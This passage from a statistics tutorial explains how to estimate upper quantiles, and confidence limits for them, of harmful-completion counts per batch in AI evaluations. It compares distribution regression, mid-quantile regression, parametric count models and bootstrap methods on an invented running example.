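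Tuning the noise also changes what the coefficients mean. At τ = 0.93 in the running example, Q_Z is 3 plus the median of the noise, so it is 3.5 with uniform noise and 3.26 with Beta(2, 5) noise, although the quantile of the count is 3 in both cases. At τ = 0.95, Q_Z is 4 for any noise that spans the whole range from 0 to 1. Tweedie noise has no upper limit, so Wang has to restrict its parameters to keep it below 1 in practice. Otherwise, the noise could turn one count into another.

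Bayesian versions use the asymmetric Laplace distribution too. *Bayesian Quantile Regression for Longitudinal Count Data* (Jantre, 2022) extends jittering to repeated counts from the same subject, such as several batches from one prompt in an AI evaluation. Each subject has its own random effect, which accounts for the correlation between its counts. The algorithm draws new noise at every iteration, so evaluators don't need to average separate fits. But jittered counts do not follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, so evaluators should test whether the resulting intervals have the right coverage.

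Other researchers estimate quantiles of counts without adding noise. Frumento and Salvati (2021) model the coefficients as smooth functions of τ and estimate all quantile levels together. Yamauchi, Kobayashi and Sugasawa (2024), in *Flexible Bayesian Quantile Regression for Counts via Generative Modeling*, assume that each count is a hidden continuous value rounded up, so a count of 3 means a value above 2 and at most 3. They fit a flexible mixture of truncated normal distributions jointly to the hidden values and the covariates, and calculate the hidden value's τ-quantile for each observation. They then regress these quantiles on the covariates and round the predictions up. They repeat the calculation for many draws from the fitted model to estimate the uncertainty.

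In simulations by Yamauchi and colleagues, their method had less bias and smaller errors than existing methods. On data about hospital stays after heart attacks, it detected differences between quantile levels that an existing method did not. However, the final regression is still fitted separately for each level, so the quantile curves can cross.

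## Regression through the distribution function

Jittering fits each quantile level separately, so the fitted curves can cross. Analysts can avoid this by estimating the distribution function for given covariates, F(y | x), and then reading every quantile from that estimate. Tied counts are not a problem when estimating F(y | x), because estimated probabilities, unlike estimated quantiles, have ordinary standard errors.

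Suppose the 200 batches in the running example come from an old model version, and the evaluator runs another 200 with a new version. The new data are also invented.

| Harmful completions, y | Old batches | New batches | Old P(Y > y) | New P(Y > y) | Change in log-odds of more than y (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 140 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.44 (0.21) |
| 1 | 44 | 26 | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.07 (0.26) |
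| 2 | 18 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.22 (0.33) |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.36 (0.43) |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.49 (0.58) |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.29 (0.77) |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 (1.01) |

The remaining batches have counts of 9 and 14 with the old version, and 8 and 11 with the new one. The mean falls from 0.815 to 0.745 harmful completions per batch.

### One regression per threshold

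The last column of the table comes from distribution regression, which Chernozhukov and colleagues trace to a 1972 paper by Williams and Grizzle on ordered outcomes. The method has four steps.

1. For each threshold y, record whether each batch has more than y harmful completions.
2. Fit a separate binary regression to each of these yes-or-no outcomes, for example log-odds(Y > y) = a(y) + b₁(y)x₁ + b₂(y)x₂ + …
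3. Subtract the fitted probabilities from 1 to get F(y | x), and correct any place where it falls as y rises.
4. Take the smallest y for which F(y | x) is at least τ.

With version as the only covariate, the fitted probabilities equal the observed shares. The new version's F is 0.93 at 3 and 0.96 at 4, so its 0.95 quantile is 4, compared with 3 for the old version. The 0.9 quantile rises from 2 to 3, and the 0.99 quantile is 6 for both. The new version has fewer batches with any harm but more with at least 3 harmful completions. However, only the coefficient at threshold 0 is at least two standard errors from zero. The 0.95 quantile changes because the new version has 14 batches with more than 3 harmful completions and the old version has 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

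Distribution regression is useful when there are too many combinations of covariates to estimate F separately for each. In the earlier Poisson example, linear quantile regression needed a false interaction between version and role-play. The new version raises the log-odds of more than two harmful completions by similar amounts, 1.83 for ordinary prompts and 1.76 for role-play. With equal numbers of batches in the four groups, a distribution regression without an interaction would return the correct 0.95 quantile for each group in large samples.

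Because each threshold has its own regression, the fitted F can decrease as the threshold rises. Suppose that for some prompt length the fitted values of F at 3, 4, 5 and 6 are 0.941, 0.954, 0.948 and 0.972. Chernozhukov and colleagues sort them in increasing order, giving 0.941, 0.948, 0.954 and 0.972, and prove that sorting never increases the largest error in F. They also allow replacing the out-of-order values with the closest non-decreasing ones, which here are 0.951 at both 4 and 5. The 0.95 quantile is 5 after sorting and 4 after the other correction, so an evaluator should choose the correction before seeing the results.

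The coefficients are harder to interpret than those of a quantile regression. Geraci and Farcomeni object that in models of the whole distribution, the effect of a covariate on a quantile depends on the parameters in a complicated way. Chernozhukov and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting differences between quantiles instead of coefficients. To do so, they average the fitted F over all the covariate values in the data, once for each version, and then find the quantile of each average:

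F_version(y) = (1/n) Σ F_version(y | xᵢ).

If half the batches in the Poisson example are role-play, the 0.95 quantile of this average is 2 for the old version and 3 for the new one. The separate effects are 0 for ordinary prompts and 1 for role-play. Their average, 0.5, is not the change in the quantile for any set of batches.

The same averaging can correct for differences in the test prompts. Chernozhukov and colleagues used it to study a gap in test scores between Black and white seven-year-olds in the United States. They found that differences in observed background, such as home environment, could account for about two-thirds of the gap. Similarly, if a new version faced more role-play prompts than the old one, an evaluator could estimate how much of a rise in the 0.95 quantile came from the prompts.

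### Excess zeros

Distribution regression needs no special treatment for a large pile of zeros, because threshold 0 has its own regression. Other methods often split the problem into two parts: whether a batch has any harm, and how much harm it has if so. The quantile level then has to change. If 60% of batches have no harm, a 0.95 quantile must cover another 35% of all batches, out of the 40% that have some. It is therefore the 0.875 quantile of the positive counts, since 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. In general, with a share p₀ of zeros below τ, the level among positive counts is

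(τ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

In the running example, 70 of the 80 batches with any harm have three or fewer harmful completions. This share is exactly the required level of 87.5%, so the quantile is 3, as before. With the new version, 70% of batches have no harm, so the level among positive counts is 0.25/0.30 = 0.833. Of its 60 positive batches, 77% have three or fewer harmful completions and 87% have four or fewer, so the quantile is 4. A single quantile regression on the positive counts at level 0.875 would therefore use the wrong level for the new version.

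Wang and Wang (2025), in *A Semiparametric Quantile Single-Index Model for Zero-Inflated Outcomes*, estimate the chance of a positive count by logistic regression and use it to calculate the matching quantile level among the positive counts for each covariate value. They then fit a flexible curve to the quantile of the positive counts at that level. An earlier version that used straight lines predicted some negative counts.

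The method was developed for counts of gut bacteria. Often 70–80% of these are zero, while others reach the thousands. Counts that large are nearly continuous, but positive harm counts are mostly 1, 2 and 3. Removing the zeros from the running example leaves the level 0.875 exactly at the edge of a step, so the estimate would still switch between 3 and 4 from one sample to another.

Errors in the estimated share of zeros have little effect at high quantile levels. With 200 batches, an estimated share of 60% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the corresponding quantile level among positive counts by only about 1.1 points.

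Comparing only the positive counts can be misleading. If a new version eliminated the only harmful completion in each of 20 batches and changed nothing else, the mean count among batches with any harm would rise from 2.04 to 2.38.

### Mid-quantile regression

Geraci and Farcomeni replace the steps of F with the mid-quantile's curve before they fit the covariates.

1. For each batch, estimate F(y | x) at every count in the data. The estimate is a weighted share of batches with y or fewer harmful completions, and batches with similar covariates get more weight.
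2. Join the midpoints of its rises, as for a single group of batches, and read off the mid-quantile at level τ.
3. Regress these mid-quantiles, or their logarithms, on the covariates by least squares.

Statisticians call the weighting function in step 1 a kernel, K, and the estimate is

F(y | x) = Σ K(xᵢ, x)·1[Yᵢ ≤ y] / Σ K(xᵢ, x).

Step 3 uses the usual least-squares formula, β(τ) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀu, where X contains the covariates and u contains the mid-quantiles or their logarithms. It requires no added noise or numerical search.

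If the kernel keeps the two versions separate, the 0.95 mid-quantile is 3.62 for the old version. For the new version, the midpoints at 4 and 5 are 0.945 and 0.97, so the mid-quantile is 4 + 0.005/0.025 = 4.2. The version coefficient on the log scale is log(4.2/3.62) = 0.15, which means the mid-quantile increases by about 16%.

Kernels for discrete covariates often give some weight to other categories to reduce variance. If batches from the other version had a weight of 0.2, the old version's F(3) would be (0.95 + 0.2 × 0.93)/1.2 = 0.947, which is below 0.95, so its ordinary 0.95 quantile would become 4. The mid-quantile would change much less. Geraci and Farcomeni's proof that the estimates are consistent requires the weight on other categories to shrink to zero as the sample grows.

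The least-squares formula applies only when every batch's curve reaches the level τ. This requires τ to lie between the highest of the bottom midpoints and the lowest of the top midpoints, a range of 0.35 to 0.9975 for the two versions. Upper quantiles usually fall inside the range, but small groups can exclude them. If a group has 40 batches and one of them has the largest count in the data, the group's top midpoint is 1 − 0.5/40 = 0.9875, so the formula cannot be used at τ = 0.99.

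When τ is outside the range, Geraci and Farcomeni search numerically for the fit that minimises the squared differences between τ and the height of each batch's curve at its fitted quantile. Geraci (2025) warns in *Qtools*, the manual for the R package that implements the method, that levels outside the range affect the estimates much as censoring would. Censoring means that the analyst knows only that a value lies beyond some limit.

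Geraci and Farcomeni simulated samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 observations, 1,000 times each. In most settings the average error was at most 3.3% of the average mid-quantile. It reached 11% for Poisson counts with two continuous covariates, at the outer quantile levels in the smaller samples. Nominal 95% intervals for the slope contained the true value between 92.5% and 98.5% of the time at levels 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

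These simulations are weak evidence about upper quantiles of harm counts. They covered levels from 0.2 to 0.8, except for binary outcomes, where they covered only the median. In the Poisson setting with one covariate, the average mid-quantiles were between 244 and 266, where a step of one hardly matters. Precision was also worse towards the top of the tested levels. With 1,000 observations, the typical error was 1.0 at level 0.4 and 2.1 at level 0.8.

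The comparison with jittering used the same Poisson setting, because the two methods generally estimate different quantities. At quantile levels from 0.3 to 0.7, the jittering slope had a variance 21% to 44% larger than the mid-quantile slope did. At level 0.8, its variance was 6% smaller with 100 observations and 7% larger with 1,000, so the mid-quantile method had almost no advantage.

Their analysis of prescription drugs taken by 2,524 American adults has a similar pattern. At the 0.75 quantile, all nine standard errors were smaller with mid-quantile regression than with jittering, most by about half. At 0.9, the differences were mostly much smaller, and jittering had the smaller standard error for two of the nine coefficients. Small standard errors did not guarantee sensible predictions, as both models put the 0.9 quantile for a 40-year-old white woman with a circulatory disease at 90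 or more prescription drugs.

Another of their examples, deaths per terrorist attack from 2008 to 2017, is closer to AI incident data. Most attacks killed few people and a handful killed many. Across 2,014 attacks in Western Europe, the median number of deaths rose by an estimated 2.1% a year (90% interval −5.9% to 10.9%), and the 0.9 quantile rose by 22.1% (2.4% to 45.5%). In East Asia, where the two deadliest attacks killed 50 and 184 people, the jittering curves for the 0.7 and 0.8 quantiles crossed. Geraci and Farcomeni suggest that interpolation may have an advantage when there are large gaps between counts.

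An evaluator who needs a whole number has to convert the mid-quantile to one. The Qtools manual recommends rounding it when the possible counts are consecutive whole numbers. In the running example, rounding to the nearest whole number turns 3.62 into 4, although the ordinary quantile is 3. The mid-quantile at which the ordinary quantile moves from one count to the next is halfway between them only if the two counts are equally common. In an upper tail, each count is usually rarer than the one before, so the move happens past the halfway point and rounding errs towards the higher count.

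Geraci and Farcomeni also show how to recover F exactly from the midpoints G, starting at the lowest count:

F(0) = 2G(0), F(1) = 2G(1) − F(0), F(2) = 2G(2) − F(1), and so on.

For the running example, this gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.91, as it should.

Kernel estimates deteriorate when there are many covariates, because few batches resemble any given batch, so Geraci and Farcomeni suggest estimating F with a separate binary regression for each count. This makes distribution regression the first step of their method. *Mid-quantile regression for discrete panel data* (Russo, Farcomeni and Geraci, 2024) extends the method to repeated measurements, such as several batches from the same prompt, by adding a penalty that accounts for the dependence between them.

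### Continuous counterparts of count models

An analyst who assumes a family of distributions can get the whole of F by estimating only a few parameters. Padellini and Rue do this with the continuous versions of the Poisson, binomial and negative binomial distributions. In a Poisson model, each value of the continuous τ-quantile corresponds to exactly one mean. They therefore write the logarithm of the quantile as a linear function of the covariates, convert the quantile into a mean, and choose the coefficients that make the observed counts most likely.

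In *Conditional Quantile Functions for Zero-Inflated Longitudinal Count Data*, Lamarche, Shi and Young (2024) fit an ordinary count model, calculate each observation's continuous quantile from the fitted distribution, and regress those quantiles on the covariates. They designed the method for repeated counts, many of them zero, from the same people, and applied it to the number of doctor visits per year.

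When version is the only covariate and the model is Poisson, both methods give the same result because the mean determines every quantile. The model's continuous 0.95 quantile is just under 2 for the old version and 1.86 for the new one, a slight improvement, whereas the observed 0.95 quantile rose from 3 to 4. Other distribution families give different results.

| | Old, τ = 0.95 | New, τ = 0.95 | Old, τ = 0.99 | New, τ = 0.99 |
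|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed batches | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Poisson | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Negative binomial | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

A zero-inflated Poisson model assumes that some batches can never contain harm and that the rest follow a Poisson distribution. It matches the number of zeros exactly, and here it also gets both 0.95 quantiles right. Like the plain Poisson model, though, it underestimates the upper tail, predicting 0.7 old-version batches with more than five harmful completions when there were three. The negative binomial, matched to each version's mean and variance, has a longer tail but gives the two versions the same quantiles.

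Choosing the wrong distribution family causes the largest errors in the tail because the bulk of the data determines the parameters. Of the 200 old-version batches, 182 have two or fewer harmful completions, and a distribution that fits them well can be far off for the other 18. More batches would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error. The standard errors would not reflect it either, because they would be calculated as if the family were correct.

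Yamauchi and colleagues point out that the continuous version of the zero-inflated model has no unique quantile at levels below the share of batches that can never contain harm. This rarely matters at τ = 0.95, but that share could exceed 95% for a very safe model.

Padellini and Rue simulated 300 data sets from the Poisson family, which their method assumed, and found that their quantile curves crossed less often than those from jittering. They also applied the method to hospital admissions for self-harm in 6,791 areas of England, but fitted only the three quartiles. Neither the simulation nor the application tested the method in an upper tail or with the wrong distribution family.

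### A Bayesian mixture

Yamauchi and colleagues ran that test when they compared their method with a continuous Poisson or zero-inflated Poisson model and a Bayesian form of jittering. Their method is the mixture of truncated normal distributions from the previous section. It handles excess zeros without a separate model because some of its components can concentrate on the hidden values that round up to zero.

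Each of the six settings had 1,000 observations. The table gives the squared error of the estimated 0.9 quantile, summed over the range of the covariate.

| True distribution | Mixture | Poisson or zero-inflated Poisson | Jittering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Poisson and binomial mixture | 4.3 | 194.0 | 17.2 |
| Rounded normal mixture | 3.4 | 43.0 | 38.2 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 2.2 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
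| Poisson and binomial mixture, extra zeros | 17.5 | 205.9 | 22.1 |
| Rounded normal mixture, extra zeros | 5.6 | 42.1 | 44.9 |

The parametric method was about five times as accurate as the mixture when the assumed family was correct, but its error was 7 to 45 times as large when the family was wrong. The fitted distribution was too wide in one setting and too narrow in another, so an evaluator can't assume that a misfitting Poisson model always understates an upper quantile, although it does in the running example.

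The mixture was not the best at every level, and for the median it had the largest error of the three methods in both settings that mixed Poisson and binomial counts. The results appear to come from one data set per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The highest level tested was 0.9, where a sample of 1,000 has about 100 observations above the quantile, compared with ten above the 0.95 quantile in the running example.

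The model as described also assumes continuous covariates, so an evaluator would have to adapt it for version, language and prompt type, which are categorical. It is much slower than the other methods, and each fit in the study took 22,000 simulation steps.

### Exposure as a covariate

Batches often differ in size, and agents differ in how many steps they take. Regressions for the mean usually adjust for such differences in exposure with an offset, which is the logarithm of exposure with its coefficient fixed at 1. This makes the expected count proportional to exposure. The Qtools function for mid-quantile regression also accepts an offset, but in a log-linear model it makes the mid-quantile proportional to exposure, and quantiles do not scale that way.

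Padellini and Rue show that dividing the quantile by exposure and dividing the Poisson mean by exposure are equivalent in mean regression but give different models in quantile regression. Suppose a Poisson count has a mean of 0.815 in batches of 500, so its 0.95 quantile is 2, and the evaluator wants the 0.95 quantile for batches of 5,000. Multiplying the quantile by ten gives 20. If the evaluator instead multiplies the mean by ten, the new mean is 8.15 and the 0.95 quantile is 13.

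Padellini and Rue chose to scale the quantile in their hospital study because this makes each area's result easy to interpret as a relative risk. For predicting harm counts at a new batch size, scaling the mean is correct if events are independent. With overdispersion, the right scaling also depends on what the larger batches contain.

If exposure varies in the data, the evaluator can include its logarithm as an ordinary covariate and estimate the coefficient. Wang and Wang do this with the total number of bacteria counted in each person. In the Poisson example, the coefficient for the continuous 0.95 quantile would be about 0.8 between the two batch sizes, whereas an offset fixes it at 1. The coefficient approaches 1 as exposure grows, so the evaluator should not use an estimate from small batches for much larger ones.

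In distribution regression, the effect of exposure can differ at every threshold. At threshold 0 there is a natural offset. If events are independent, the probability of no harm is exp(−rate × exposure), so

log(−log P(Y = 0)) = log(rate) + log(exposure).

A binary regression with a complementary log-log link, which uses this scale instead of log-odds, can therefore fix the coefficient at 1. Higher thresholds have no such simple rule, and the rule for zero also fails when the counts are overdispersed. None of these methods can estimate the effect of exposure if every batch has 500 completions.

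### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Main assumption | Data it needs | Behaviour at high τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution regression | The covariates have a simple effect on the log-odds at each threshold | Several batches above each threshold, for all covariate values | Unstable when few batches exceed the threshold, and no estimate beyond the largest count |
| Mid-quantile regression | The mid-quantile or its logarithm is linear in the covariates | Enough similar batches to estimate F | Sensitive to gaps between rare counts, with simulations only up to 0.8 |
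| Continuous counterpart | The family of distributions is correct | The fewest batches | Gives an answer at any level, however badly the family fits there |
| Bayesian mixture | A mixture can describe the counts and covariates together | Hundreds of batches or more | Adapts to unusual shapes, with simulations only up to 0.9 |
| Two-part quantile model | Positive counts are nearly continuous | Many batches with some harm | Leaves the steps in small counts |

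Of these methods, only distribution regression takes its final quantiles directly from F, which prevents its quantile curves from crossing. The others fit a separate equation at each quantile level, so crossing becomes possible again.

Distribution regression also makes the lack of data in the tail easy to see. In the two-version example, the standard error of the version coefficient grows from 0.21 at threshold 0 to 1.01 at threshold 6. At threshold 11, one old-version batch exceeds the threshold and no new-version batch does, so the estimated coefficient is minus infinity. A Poisson regression on the same batches would give a single version coefficient with a small standard error and apply it to every quantile.

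An analyst can make the estimates less variable by giving all thresholds the same coefficient, as in ordered logistic regression. The many batches with low counts then help to estimate the effect in the tail, but this works only if the covariate has the same effect at low and high thresholds. In the two-version example, the common coefficient would be negative because the new version has far fewer batches with any harm, so the model would miss the apparent increase above two harmful completions. Only 24 batches across both versions had more than three harmful completions, which is too few to tell whether that increase is real.

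To compare two versions on the same prompts, the evaluator can compare the two observed distributions directly. Distribution regression is a good default when there are several covariates and at least a few dozen batches above the thresholds of interest. With fewer batches above them, the evaluator must assume something about the tail, and should fit at least two families to see how much the answer depends on that assumption. In the two-version example, the three fitted families gave estimates of 3, 5 and 7 for the old version's 0.99 quantile.

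## Confidence limits for a count quantile

The 0.95 quantile of the running example is 3, but the true quantile of the model's future batches may be higher. An evaluator can account for this by reporting an upper confidence limit, a number that the true quantile will exceed in at most 5% of evaluations. The evaluator can compute such a limit from the sorted counts without assuming a shape for the distribution.

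### A limit from the sorted counts

Sort the n counts from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest, Y₍ₖ₎, as the upper limit for Q(τ). This limit is too low only if at least k batches have counts below Q(τ). A single batch falls below Q(τ) with a probability less than τ, because Q(τ) is the smallest count at which F reaches τ. Therefore

P(Y₍ₖ₎ < Q(τ)) ≤ P(B ≥ k),

where B has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability τ. The evaluator chooses the smallest k for which the right side is at most 5%.

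With 200 batches and τ = 0.95, P(B ≥ k) is 6.2% for k = 195 and 2.6% for k = 196. The limit is therefore the 196th smallest count, which is 5 in the running example. The 195th is 4, so the evaluator just misses a limit of 4. The same reasoning applied from below gives a lower limit, and a two-sided 95% interval for Q(0.95) runs from 3 to 5.

An evaluator can get the same upper limit for the quantile from exceedance probabilities. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) 95% upper limit is 5.2% for P(Y > 4) and 3.8% for P(Y > 5), so 5 is the smallest count whose exceedance probability is at most 5% with 95% confidence.

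The limit remains valid when counts are tied. The two sides of the inequality are equal for continuous data, because the probability of falling below Q(τ) is then exactly τ. With counts, that probability is smaller, so the limit fails less often than the binomial calculation allows. If the table in the running example were the true distribution, only 91% of batches would fall below the true quantile of 3, and the limit would be too low in about one evaluation in 20,000. It would be 3 in 2.6% of evaluations, 4 in 41%, 5 in 38% and 6 or more in 18%.

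The limits remain valid but conservative for discrete data, a result that Chernozhukov and colleagues trace to a 1945 paper by Scheffé and Tukey. An evaluator cannot safely remove the excess caution, because its size depends on the unknown F. If F(3) were 0.949 instead of 0.95, the true quantile would be 4, and the limit would be too low in 2.3% of evaluations, close to the 2.6% that the binomial formula allows.

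### How many batches a limit needs

The largest count in the sample is the highest limit that the data can provide. It is below Q(τ) with a probability of at most τⁿ, so a 95% limit exists only if

τⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log(0.05)/log(τ).

At the minimum sample size, the limit is always the largest count, so one unusual or misjudged batch determines it. Using the second-largest count avoids this but requires over 50% more batches.

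| Level τ | Batches needed for any 95% limit | Batches needed to use the second-largest count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The running example has too few batches for a 95% upper limit on Q(0.99). Its largest count, 14, is an upper limit for Q(0.99) with only 87% confidence. The highest quantile that 200 batches can bound from above with 95% confidence is Q(0.985).

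For incidents per deployment, samples are often much smaller. With 12 deployments, the largest count is an upper limit with 95% confidence only for quantiles up to level 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78. If all 12 had no incidents, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that at least 78% of similar deployments would have none. The largest of the 12 counts is an upper limit for Q(0.95) with just 46% confidence.

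*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces the evalstats package, which reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The sorted-count limit is valid at any sample size, so an evaluator with 12 deployments can still report a limit for the 0.75 quantile.

### Limits for every level at once

The limit of 5 applies to a single level that the evaluator chose before seeing the data. An evaluator who wants to report several quantiles, or to choose the level later, needs limits that all hold together. Chernozhukov and colleagues obtain them from a confidence band for F, which consists of a lower curve L and an upper curve U that together enclose the whole of F with 95% probability. To convert it, read quantiles from the two curves as if they were distribution functions:

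- the lower limit for Q(τ) is the smallest count at which U reaches τ;
- the upper limit for Q(τ) is the smallest count at which L reaches τ.

This works because, if L is never above F, it reaches each level τ at the same count as F or a higher one, so the quantile read from L is never below Q(τ). Conversely, if the quantiles read from L are at or above the true ones at every level, L is never above F. The band for the quantiles is therefore correct in exactly the same samples as the band for F, and the conversion loses no coverage. Because the analyst calculates the uncertainty in the probabilities before converting to quantiles, the conversion also avoids the delta method, which fails for counts.

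The band comes from bootstrapping F itself, which is valid for counts because each estimated F(y) is an average of zeros and ones. The bootstrap gives a standard error s(y) for each threshold y and a multiplier c, chosen so that 95% of the resampled curves stay within c standard errors of the original estimate at every threshold. The band is F(y) ± c·s(y). Sorting the values along each edge of the band, as in distribution regression, never reduces the coverage.

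The next table shows a simple version for the running example. It uses the usual binomial standard errors and a conservative multiplier of 2.64 to account for six thresholds.

| Count y | F(y) | Lower curve | Upper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.509 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.748 | 0.892 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.857 | 0.963 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.909 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.946 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.962 | 1 |

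The upper curve first reaches 0.95 at a count of 2 and the lower curve at a count of 5, so the interval for Q(0.95) is 2 to 5. For Q(0.9) it is 2 to 3, and for the median it is the single value 0. The lower curve never reaches 0.99, so Q(0.99) has no upper limit.

The normal approximation used for these numbers is poor in the tail, where only three batches have counts above 5. Exact binomial limits, with the same allowance for several thresholds as the multiplier, give an interval of 2 to 6 for Q(0.95). The upper limit is one count higher than it would be if the level had been fixed in advance.

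The shape of the band strongly affects limits for upper quantiles. The oldest bands, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, have the same width everywhere. With 200 batches, the one-sided version lies 0.087 below the observed F, so it never rises above 0.913 and gives no upper limit for Q(0.95). An upper limit would require 600 batches, ten times the minimum for a sorted-count limit. Bands whose width follows the standard error are narrower in the tail, where F is close to 1.

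### Differences between two groups

Limits for the difference between two groups' quantiles follow from the limits for each group. If group A's quantile lies between a₁ and a₂ and group B's lies between b₁ and b₂, then A's quantile minus B's lies between a₁ − b₂ and a₂ − b₁.

In a comparison of two model versions, the observed 0.95 quantile rose from 3 to 4 harmful completions. To have 95% confidence in the difference, the evaluator can use a 97.5% interval for each version. Based on the sorted counts, these intervals are 3 to 5 for the old version and 3 to 6 for the new one. The interval for the change therefore runs from a fall of two harmful completions to a rise of three.

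These limits can be wider than necessary. The difference reaches its upper limit only if one quantile is at the top of its interval and the other is at the bottom, and sampling error rarely produces both extremes together. The extra width disappears when one interval is a single number, because subtracting a known number adds no uncertainty. This happens often with counts, because once the sample is large enough, the interval shrinks to one value at any level well inside a step. Chernozhukov and colleagues also prove that no uniformly narrower bands can cover both distribution functions, both quantile curves and their difference with the same joint probability.

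They applied the method to outpatient visits in the Oregon health-insurance lottery, comparing winners and losers by distribution regression with 1,000 bootstrap samples. Winning raised the number of visits. The share of people with no visits fell from 43% to 37%, and the confidence bands excluded a difference of zero at some quantile levels. At every level, the bands were consistent with winners having at least as many visits as losers. The effect persisted at the top of the distribution, so the increase did not come only from people going from no visits to one.

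That last conclusion depends on an assumption, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without insurance. Someone who sees a doctor only because they are insured might learn of a serious illness and return many times. As a check, the researchers compared only people with at least one visit. If people who would see a doctor anyway go at least as often as those who go only when insured, this comparison understates the effect on existing patients, and the estimated effect was still positive. An evaluator would face the same difficulty in asking whether a new model version does more harm in batches that already contained some harm.

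In simulations with Poisson counts, the bands performed as the theory predicts. One group had a mean of 3 and the other a mean of 3, 2.75 or 2.5, with 5,000 data sets per setting. Nominal 95% bands for a single group contained the whole true quantile curve 95% to 96% of the time. The results for the difference between groups with means of 3 and 2.75 were as follows.

| Observations per group | Bands containing the true difference | Bands detecting a difference |
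|---|---|---|
| 400 | 98% | 3% |
| 1,600 | 96% | 48% |
| 6,400 | 95% | 100% |

When the two groups were identical, the bands contained the true difference in every simulation. With 400 observations per group, they were about a third as wide on average as bands from bootstrapping the difference directly (1.28 against 3.81). But they almost never detected an 8% difference in the mean at that sample size, and most evaluations have fewer batches. The simulations covered only quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.95 or 0.99, where few batches determine the curve, the normal approximation is less reliable, and exact binomial limits are safer.

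### Resampling fewer batches

Evaluators who report a mid-quantile or another interpolated quantile need confidence limits for that quantile instead. The m-out-of-n bootstrap, with m much smaller than n, provides them even if the evaluator does not know whether the true curve bends at τ. It has four steps.

1. Calculate the mid-quantile q from all n batches.
2. Draw m batches with replacement and calculate their mid-quantile, q*.
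3. Record √m(q* − q), and repeat many times.
4. Let c₁ and c₂ be the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles of the recorded values. The 95% interval is q − c₂/√n to q − c₁/√n.

The smaller resamples matter when the true mid-quantile is at a bend, because the bootstrap measures errors from the estimate q, which lies slightly to one side of the bend. Jentsch and Leucht show that the distance from q to the bend, relative to the spread of the resampled values, is of order √(m/n). This ratio shrinks to zero in large samples if m grows more slowly than n, but not if m = n.

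In practice it disappears slowly. With the common choice m = n^(2/3), m is 34 for the 200 batches in the running example, and √(m/n) is still 0.41. For 5,000 batches, m is 292 and the ratio is 0.24. Small resamples cause another problem at high quantile levels. In a resample of 34 batches, the mid-quantile's curve reaches at most 1 − 0.5/34 = 0.985, so at τ = 0.99 each resample would return its largest count.

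Jentsch and Leucht tested the method only on medians, so their results give little evidence that it works for upper quantiles. For binomial counts and samples of 100 to 5,000, their nominal 95% intervals with m = n^(2/3) covered the true mid-median between 87.7% and 96.0% of the time. Coverage was lowest for samples of 100 counts of heads in two coin flips, where the true mid-median lies exactly at a bend.

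The method also works for ordinary quantiles, but awkwardly. The ordinary sample quantile of a count takes very few values, so a 95% confidence set usually covers the true quantile too often or too seldom. To reach exactly 95%, Jentsch and Leucht calculate a larger and a smaller set and choose between them at random. Two evaluators with identical data could then report different limits. The sorted-count limit is simpler, needs no random choice and holds in samples of any size, so it is better for an ordinary quantile.

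An evaluator can round up an upper limit for the mid-quantile to get one for the ordinary quantile, because the ordinary quantile is never above the next possible count after the mid-quantile. In the running example, the mid-quantile is 3.62 with a standard error of 0.41. A rough one-sided 95% limit is 3.62 + 1.645 × 0.41 = 4.3, which rounds up to 5.

### Batches that share prompts

The binomial calculation assumes that the batches are independent. If the 200 batches instead came from 40 prompts, five from each, the batches from a dangerous prompt would all tend to have high counts. The 200 batches would then contain less information than 200 independent ones.

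The overdispersion formula gives a rough estimate of how much correlation between batches of the same prompt reduces the effective sample size. Let ρ be the correlation between two such batches in whether their counts exceed 3. With five batches per prompt, the variance of the estimated exceedance probability grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, this factor is 3, and the 200 batches are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. This is just above the minimum of 59 needed for a 95% upper limit on Q(0.95), and the approximate limit rises from 5 to 14, the largest count in the data. If ρ were 1, the batches would be equivalent to only 40 independent ones, too few for a 95% limit.

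This correction is needed when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about prompts that were not in the test, which is usually the aim of a safety evaluation. If the quantile concerns only further batches from the same 40 prompts in the same proportions, the original limit of 5 remains valid. With the prompts fixed, the batches are independent, and the number of batches with counts above any given threshold varies less than a binomial count with the same mean.

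Keeping one randomly chosen batch per prompt restores independence but discards most of the data. With 40 prompts, the highest quantile level with a 95% upper confidence limit would be 0.93. It would have been better to spread the same number of completions over more prompts, with fewer batches each.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on clustered questions, such as multiple questions about one passage of text. They simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions in which the success rate varied between clusters according to a beta distribution. Ordinary standard errors were too small. Clustered standard errors, which account for the observed correlation within clusters, also failed in small samples. Only intervals from a Bayesian model with the same beta-binomial structure as the data had the right coverage at every sample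 size.

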